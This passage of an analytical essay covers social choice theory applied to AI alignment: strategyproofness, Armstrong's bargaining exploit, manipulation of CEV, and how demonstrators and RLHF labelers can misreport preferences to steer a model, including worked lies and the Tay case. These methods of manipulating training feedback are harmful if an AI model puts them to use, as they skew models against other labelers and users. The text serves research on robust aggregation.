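Conitzer and colleagues give a similar example with ratings of a model's response. One evaluator thinks it deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. By reporting 0, she lowers the average from 5 to 4, closer to the 3 she wants. The median would have stayed at 6, so exaggerating would not have helped her, as in the office temperature example. But if the ratings decide which of several responses wins, she cares about the winner rather than any single rating, and Gibbard's theorem applies again.

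Harsanyi's theorem is about people's true utilities, so it doesn't justify adding up reported utilities if doing so leads people to misreport them.

### Bargaining with liars

If people instead bargained over what the AI does, they could still gain by lying about their preferences. Stuart Armstrong (2013), in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable*, builds on his short proof of this for two players, X and Y. The proof covers any rule that turns their reported utilities into an option or a lottery over options. It assumes that the rule treats the players symmetrically and never chooses an outcome when an available alternative is better for one player and at least as good for the other.

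The table gives utilities for X first and Y second. In each case one player lies, and the reports end up the same.

| Option | True utilities, case 1 | True utilities, case 2 | Reported utilities, both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Q | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.95, 0.4 |
| R | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| S | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.6 |
| T | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.55, 0.55 |

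Both cases are symmetric if the players are honest, so the rule must choose Q in case 1 and T in case 2. But if Y lies in case 1 by reporting 0.4 for Q, and X lies in case 2 by reporting 0.95 for Q and 0.6 for S, the reports are the same in both cases. The rule depends only on the reports, so it must then give the same result in both.

Given those reports, S and T each leave both players worse off than some lottery between P and Q would. The rule must therefore choose P, Q, R, a lottery between P and Q, or a lottery between Q and R.

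- If the result gives P any chance, Y's lie pays in case 1. She gets P, worth 1 to her, or a lottery between P and Q, worth more than the 0.95 she would have got honestly.
- If the result gives P no chance, X's lie pays in case 2. He gets Q, R or a lottery between them, worth at least 0.6 to him, where honesty would have got him 0.55.

So every such rule rewards a lie in at least one of the two cases. Suppose the rule gives both players equal reported utility. It then chooses Q with probability 20/31 and P with probability 11/31, so each player's reported utility is 19/31. In case 1, Y's lie raises Y's true utility to 30/31, or about 0.97, a gain of less than 0.02, while X's utility falls from 0.95 to about 0.61, a loss of about 0.34.

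Armstrong then asks how bad this can get under two standard bargaining rules, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions. Both accept only deals that leave each side better off than some default. A liar who knows everyone's preferences can force any such deal by claiming that every other deal is worse for her than the default. If both sides do this, they usually end up with the default. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want people to negotiate norms for many different AI systems instead of aggregating preferences into one objective. Armstrong's result is a problem for this proposal because people can misstate their interests in negotiations too, though negotiation may well be fairer or more practical.

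He later wrote that the only strategyproof bargaining rules seem to be variants of random dictatorship. These rules don't reward lying, but they can miss outcomes that everyone would prefer. In case 1, letting the winner of a coin toss choose is worth only 0.5 to each player, when both could have had 0.95. Hylland's theorem supports his claim for rules that always choose an option when everyone likes it best. Without that requirement, the claim is too strong, because drawing two options at random and voting between them is also strategyproof. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, note that nobody has found an explicit description of all strategyproof rules for people who maximize expected utility.

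They also give a more useful exception. Suppose an AI will make many separate choices between two actions, and each person's utility is the sum of what she gets from each choice. A majority vote on every choice is strategyproof, because the result of one vote doesn't change how much utility she gets from another choice. The earlier theorems don't apply because adding utilities in this way restricts the preferences people can have over the AI's behaviour as a whole. But majority votes don't measure how strong people's preferences are, so someone with a great deal at stake in one choice counts no more than someone who barely cares.

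Armstrong considered four remedies. The first is to accept a rule that is hard to exploit and lose most of the gains from trade. The second and third are to hide one's own preferences and to deal with many parties at once, so that a liar can't tailor the lie. Conitzer and colleagues agree that ignorance of other people's preferences may reduce the incentive to lie, but warn that one often can't guarantee it. The fourth remedy is to find out what the other side really values, for example by inspecting its history or, if it is a program, its code.

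### An AI that already knows what people want

CEV relies on something like this last remedy. The AI works out what people would want instead of having them vote, and if it knows the truth, lying to it has no effect. This is the best reply to anyone who cites the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem against CEV.

 

The reply is correct but incomplete. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem concerns procedures whose outcome depends on what people choose to do. If an AI knew everyone's utilities without relying on anything people could choose to do, they would have no way to manipulate the outcome. Arrow's theorem would still apply if the AI combined rankings, but it could add up true utilities instead, once someone had chosen the weights.

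The difficulty is that the AI would have to learn what people want. If it infers this from what they say, buy and click on, their behaviour functions as a vote. Gibbard's general theorem covers this case, since an action in his sense can be a whole course of conduct. People who know that the AI is watching can act as if they wanted something else.

Pretending is harder here than on a ballot, since someone who feigns a love of opera has to sit through operas. But these burdens aren't designed to make honesty the best strategy, as Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments are, and they would be small compared with the benefit of influencing what a very powerful AI does. The AI could also use evidence that people couldn't have shaped strategically, such as records from before anyone knew of the plan. How much it could learn about people's preferences from such evidence is an open question.

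People can also change what they want. A commenter on lukeprog's post imagined editing his own mind to multiply all his utilities by 100. His choices would stay the same, but he would have far more "votes" in any sum of people's utilities. In the comments on *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV*, the writer gwern compared the incentive to do this with the incentive to stuff ballot boxes. Even an AI that read minds perfectly would record the new utilities, because the person would really have them. Rescaling everyone's utilities to the same range would cancel a uniform increase, but not a change in how much someone values one option relative to others.

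Baum (2024) surveys this wider kind of influence in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*. He uses "manipulation" for any action, including misreporting, that shifts society's aggregate values in the actor's favour. People can also manipulate the result by changing whose values count. In one of his examples, a country that has invested in AI research builds an AI to follow the values of everyone alive. Its rival, which has invested in weapons, kills the first country's entire population, and the AI then follows the rival's values. Baum thinks states would rarely kill on that scale to influence an AI, but might do so to control a superintelligent one. If the values of AI systems also counted, someone could make many copies of an AI that shared their own values.

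None of this is manipulation in the Gibbard–Satterthwaite sense, and a strategyproof rule does not prevent it. Random dictatorship gives nobody a reason to lie about their preferences, but each opponent's death raises the chance that the randomly chosen dictator will come from one's own side.

Commenters on the Harsanyi post considered counting only the people alive at some fixed time. If that time is in the past, nobody can gain influence by killing opponents or by having children who share their values. But this rule leaves out everyone born later, and it preserves the effects of earlier violence. Baum points to the genocide of Indigenous peoples in the Americas, whose values would carry more weight today if more of them had survived.

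Baum grants that CEV may not be vulnerable to attempts to change people's current values, but he expects it to face other forms of manipulation. One comes from the designers, who have to decide whom to count, how to extrapolate people's values and how to combine the results. Society's aggregate values can't settle these questions, because there is no aggregate until someone has answered them. If several answers are defensible, a designer can choose the one that leads to the outcome she prefers.

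## When an AI learns from people who want to steer it

If an AI learns what people want from what they do, people have a reason to act differently than they otherwise would. Researchers have worked out the consequences for two common training methods. One is learning from demonstrations, in which a robot watches people act and infers their goals. The other is RLHF, in which labelers compare a model's outputs.

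### Demonstrations

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that watches several people each perform a task once, infers how much reward each person gets from different outcomes, and acts to maximize the total. Gibbard's 1978 theorem applies because there are finitely many possible demonstrations. Someone's best demonstration will therefore sometimes depend on what the others do, except under random dictatorship and the similar lotteries described earlier.

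One might hope that a useful lie would be too hard to find, but for a standard method called feature matching it is easy. The method describes behaviour by counts of features, such as hours spent on each part of a garden, and makes the robot's expected counts equal the average of the demonstrations. If there are $N$ people and person $i$ wants the robot's counts to be $\phi^*$, her best demonstration is the one whose counts come closest to

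$$N\phi^* - \sum_{j \neq i} \phi(\tau_j),$$

where $\phi(\tau_j)$ stands for the counts in person $j$'s demonstration. Suppose two people show a robot how to divide ten hours between flowers and vegetables. One of them spends two hours on flowers, and the other wants the robot to spend six. If she demonstrates six hours, the robot spends four. If she demonstrates ten, it spends six. She has to know what the other person demonstrated, but given that, Fickinger and colleagues prove that a computer can find her best demonstration in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows only as a fixed power of the size of the task.

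Their remedy is to collect demonstrations in situations where people have to live with the results. The gardener is less likely to exaggerate if she is planting her own garden. Person $i$ then chooses her demonstration $\tau_i$ to maximize

$$\beta R_i(\tau_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[R_i(\tau_{\text{robot}})\right],$$

where $R_i$ is her reward, $\tau_{\text{robot}}$ is what the robot does, and $\beta$ is how much her own demonstration matters to her relative to the robot's behaviour.

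They illustrate this with a plurality vote among three voters and three options, with ties broken at random and each voter's utilities adding up to 1. One voter values A, B and C at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other two vote for B and C. Voting for A produces a three-way tie, worth 0.33 to her on average, while voting for B elects B, worth 0.4, so she lies. If $\beta = 1$, she also gets the value of whatever she votes for. Honesty is then worth 0.83 and the lie 0.80, so she votes for A. Without this added value, the best vote depends on what others do for 1/3 of all possible utilities. With $\beta = 1$, this falls to 1/9, and the voters who still lie like their top two options almost equally.

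Full honesty requires much higher stakes. If rewards are whole numbers from 0 to $M$, Fickinger and colleagues give the condition $\beta > M$, because a person who gives a demonstration that isn't her best loses at least $\beta$ and can gain at most $M$ from the robot's action. If rewards can take any value, the condition is $\beta > M/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the smallest gap between anyone's best reward and their next best. With $M = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, people would have to care over 100 times as much about their own demonstration as about what the robot does. Both conditions assume the robot takes a single action. Over $T$ actions, its behaviour could be worth up to $TM$, so the threshold would have to be higher.

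Few real cases seem likely to meet this condition, because people usually train a robot so that it will keep acting long after the demonstrations end. The remedy is more plausible as a way to make lying rarer.

Honest demonstrations can also reveal too little. If two people value three options at (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6), the middle option has the highest total value, but neither person would demonstrate it. Fickinger and colleagues suggest that the robot work with each person repeatedly and grant the reward for an action only the first time that person chooses it. People then reveal more of their ranking as they work through the actions. With $M$ actions, the total value of the robot's final choice is within a factor of order $\sqrt{M \log M}$ of the best possible.

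### Why reward learning works like a Borda count

In RLHF, standard training gives each output $y$ a score $r(y)$. It assumes that a labeler prefers $y$ to $z$ with probability $\sigma(r(y) - r(z))$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ rises from 0 to 1 as $t$ increases, and it looks for the scores that make the actual labels most likely. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that, under the ideal conditions mentioned earlier, this ranks outputs as the Borda count would. At the best fit, no change to a single score can improve the result. This is true only if each output's predicted win rate equals its actual one:

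$$\mathbb{E}_z\left[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))\right] = \mathbb{E}_z\left[P(y \succ z)\right].$$

Here $P(y \succ z)$ is the share of labelers who prefer $y$ to $z$, and the average is over the outputs that $y$ might be compared with. The right-hand side is the Borda count of $y$, rescaled. The left-hand side increases with $r(y)$, so an output with a higher Borda count must get a higher score.

The equation goes back to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournaments. Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell restated the result for RLHF in 2023. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) points out that training methods can apply the Borda count even when their designers mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences.

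The lie that worked under the Borda count therefore works here too. If the 23 voters from the earlier example were labelers who compared every pair and answered honestly, C would get the highest score. If two of the nine BCA labelers instead claimed to prefer A to C, B would get the highest score.

Many developers replace the labels for each pair with the majority's choice before training. Halpern and colleagues explain that this produces a different voting rule, Copeland's, which ranks outputs by how many majority contests they win. Labelers can manipulate this rule too. Among the 23, each option wins one contest, so all three tie. An ABC labeler who would rather have B for certain than a random choice among the three can report that she prefers B to A, and B then wins both its contests.

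Real reward models can't represent every possible assignment of scores to outputs, so they only approximate the Borda count. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove that some reward models more flexible than linear ones, including polynomials of any fixed degree, can still rank an output above one that every labeler prefers to it.

Whether labelers can gain by lying also depends on what developers do with the scores. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a case where they can't. In this case, the model faces the same two-way choices in use as in training and picks each answer with the probability its scores predict, and each labeler's utility is linear in a fixed set of features and adds up over the choices. On average, labelers then do exactly as well as if the model drew one of them at random for each choice and followed that person's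 label. A label records only which answer is better, so labelers can't exaggerate a preference or gain by lying about it. This guarantee no longer holds if developers push the model towards its highest-scoring outputs. Halpern and colleagues note that when this push is strong, even a small gap between two scores can greatly change how often the model gives each answer.

### A labeler who exaggerates

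*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that estimate each labeler's preferences separately and then combine them. It assumes that a labeler's value for an output is a weighted sum of a fixed set of the output's features.

Suppose each output has two features, detail and warmth. Labeler 1 cares only about detail, with weights (1, 0), and labeler 2 cares only about warmth, with weights (0, 1). Output a has features (1/2, 1/2) and output b has (3/4, 0). The method chooses the output with the higher total value.

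| | Output a | Output b |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1, true value | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Labeler 2, true value | 1/2 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 3/4 |
| Labeler 1, value reported with weights (1, −1) | 0 | 3/4 |
| Total if labeler 1 lies | 1/2 | 3/4 |

If both labelers are honest, the method chooses a. But labeler 1 can answer every comparison as if she disliked warmth as much as she likes detail. The method then chooses b, which raises her value from 1/2 to 3/4 and lowers labeler 2's value to 0.

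A method that protects the worse-off labeler by maximizing the lower of the two values can also be manipulated. Suppose labeler 2's weights are (1/2, 1/2) instead. Output a is worth 1/2 to both labelers, while b is worth 3/8 to labeler 2, so the method chooses a. If labeler 1 again reports (1, −1), she appears to get nothing from a, and the method switches to b.

One liar can also do almost unlimited damage. In another of their examples, output b contains a great deal of a feature nobody cares about and a trace of something labeler 1 likes. She claims to care intensely about the useless feature. Her report outweighs those of all the other labelers, who lose nearly everything so that she can have the trace. The example works because each of the others has weak preferences, so one person reporting the maximum strength can match all of them combined. With three or more labelers, scaling everyone's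 weights to the same overall size would block this particular lie.

### The price of strategyproofness

A strategyproof method rules out all such lies, but Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ labelers it may achieve only $1/k$ of the best possible social welfare. Their proof turns the training method into a voting rule. They give every output its own feature, so that labelers can value the outputs in any way. They then turn each ranking into values by making a labeler's favourite worth 1, her second choice slightly less, and everything else almost nothing. If the training method is strategyproof, so is the voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof voting rule that doesn't use chance is a dictatorship or has at most two possible results.

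- Under a dictatorship, suppose the dictator ranks X first and Y second, and everyone else ranks Y first and X last. X wins with a total value of about 1, although Y is worth almost $k$.
- If only two outputs can ever win, suppose everyone ranks two other outputs above both of them. Whichever wins is worth almost nothing to anyone.

Choosing the output partly at random doesn't help in the worst case. Suppose each labeler has a different favourite but they all have the same second choice, which is worth almost $k$ in total, while any other output is worth about 1. By Gibbard's theorem, the method must be a mixture of rules that let one labeler decide and rules with only two possible results. A labeler who decides picks her own favourite. The two-result rules might pick the shared second choice, but if many different outputs could fill that role, at least one of them has almost no chance of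 winning. When that output is everybody's second choice, the method gets about $1/k$ of the best total.

This limit is tight if no labeler gives any output a negative value. A random dictatorship with equal odds gives each labeler her favourite with probability $1/k$, which guarantees at least $1/k$ of the best total, or 1% with 100 labelers. Most real cases will be much less extreme, but one would want an AI to find compromises such as an answer that everyone ranks a close second.

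### Taking the median

Kleine Buening and colleagues get around the theorem by restricting the problem. They assume that each feature of a model can take any value within a fixed range, independently of the others. A model could, for example, be as detailed and as warm as possible at once. For any given weights, the best model then has every positively weighted feature at its maximum and every negatively weighted feature at its minimum. Labelers in effect make a separate two-way choice about each feature, and majority voting on two-way choices is strategyproof.

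Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, works as follows. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that best explains a labeler's comparisons.)

1. Estimate each labeler's weights from her own comparisons.
2. Put a margin of error around each estimate.
3. For every combination of weights within those margins, take the median weight on each feature.
4. Rate each possible model by its worst result under any of these medians, and choose the model with the best rating.

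If the algorithm knew the reported weights exactly, nobody could gain by lying. A labeler who likes warmth already counts towards a positive median, and claiming to love it can't make the median positive if most people dislike it. With limited data, however, an estimate can have the wrong sign, so labelers may gain a little by misreporting. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the possible gain for labeler $i$ is at most

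$$\kappa_i \sqrt{d/n},$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $n$ is the number of comparisons per labeler, and $\kappa_i$ is larger when her comparisons tell the algorithm less about the models it might choose. Four times as many comparisons would halve this bound.

The assumption about features matters a lot. Suppose there are three labelers and the only outputs are a and b from before, so more detail means less warmth.

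| | Weight on detail | Weight on warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Labeler 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Labeler 3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.4 |

With the median weights, a scores 0.45 and b scores 0.375, so a wins. Labeler 1 prefers b, which is worth 0.75 to her, while a is worth 0.7. If she reports a weight of 0 on warmth, the median weight on warmth falls to 0, a's score falls to 0.25, and b wins. Real features often involve such trade-offs. For example, a short answer can't include every detail.

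Kleine Buening and colleagues also claim that the algorithm approaches the best possible policy as the numbers of labelers and comparisons grow. Again leaving out constants and logarithms, their bound on how far it falls short in average welfare is

$$\sqrt{d/k} + \kappa^* k\sqrt{d/n},$$

where $\kappa^*$ measures how poorly the comparisons cover the best policy. The second term grows with the number of labelers unless each of them also provides more comparisons. With ten times as many labelers, each would have to label about 100 times as many pairs just to keep this term the same.

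The first term has a more serious problem. In the March 2025 version of the paper, the term comes from a lemma that the median of the labelers' weights approaches their mean as more labelers join. This is true if the weights are spread symmetrically, but it can fail if they are skewed. Suppose 60% of labelers give a feature a weight of −0.1 and 40% give it +1. The median is −0.1 and the mean is +0.34, however many labelers there are. If the feature can range from −1 to 1, the algorithm sets it to −1. Average welfare is then −0.34, whereas setting the feature to 1 would give +0.34. The lemma's proof requires that fewer than half of the labelers be far from the mean on any one side, but here 60% are 0.44 below it.

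In the abstract published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, Kleine Buening and colleagues still claim convergence, provided the data cover the possible policies well enough. Better coverage can't solve this problem, because the example already assumes that the algorithm knows everyone's weights exactly. The claim needs an assumption about the labelers, for example that the mean and median weights on each feature have the same sign.

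Replacing the median with another strategyproof rule wouldn't help. If a labeler could get more of a feature by reporting +1 than by reporting +0.1, she would report +1 even when her true weight was +0.1. So a strategyproof rule can use only the sign of her weight. It therefore gives the same result in the example as it would if 60% of labelers had a weight of −1 and 40% had +0.1, even though the mean would then be −0.56 and the feature should be at its minimum.

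How much welfare this loses in practice depends on how often a minority with strong preferences faces a majority with weak ones. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorship can lose almost all the achievable welfare in such cases. They also tested it on people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses, and found only limited losses. In the kidney and food choices, people mostly agreed on whether a feature should count for or against an option, and differed over how much. These results are encouraging, but the study tested random dictatorship, not the median algorithm.

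### Payments and actual behaviour

Another option is to pay or charge labelers. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite several such proposals for RLHF, many of them based on Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments. Payments could avoid the $1/k$ limit because they change what labelers stand to gain, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider them often impractical. Payments seem better suited to companies bidding to influence a model than to workers hired to label its outputs.

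Paid workers may also give bad labels because careful work takes effort. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan therefore look for rules that encourage both effort and truthfulness. A labeler who clicks at random isn't trying to steer the model, so making a method strategyproof in the sense used here wouldn't make her more careful.

None of these papers measures how often labelers misreport their preferences to influence a model. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove what a strategic labeler could achieve, and Wojtowicz and colleagues treat the choices in their datasets as people's real preferences. Someone who labels a few hundred outputs for a model she will never use probably has little reason to lie, but an organised group that cares what a popular chatbot says about its cause has much more reason to.

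Fickinger and colleagues discuss one real case, Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that learned from users' tweets. In less than 24 hours, pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks, partly by sending extreme messages, which Fickinger and colleagues compare to exaggerating one's preferences, and partly by sending many of them. This isn't a clear case of misreporting, since the pranksters apparently wanted an offensive chatbot and behaved accordingly. A strategyproof rule also wouldn't stop people from gaining influence by sending more messages or opening more accounts.

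Fickinger and colleagues argue that Tay would have been safe if it had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive messages have consequences for the sender. That would probably have kept out the racist remarks. But their proof that people will give honest demonstrations assumes that the consequences of a demonstration depend only on what the person giving it values. At work, people also care what their employer thinks, so Tay would have learned how people write when their employer might read it.
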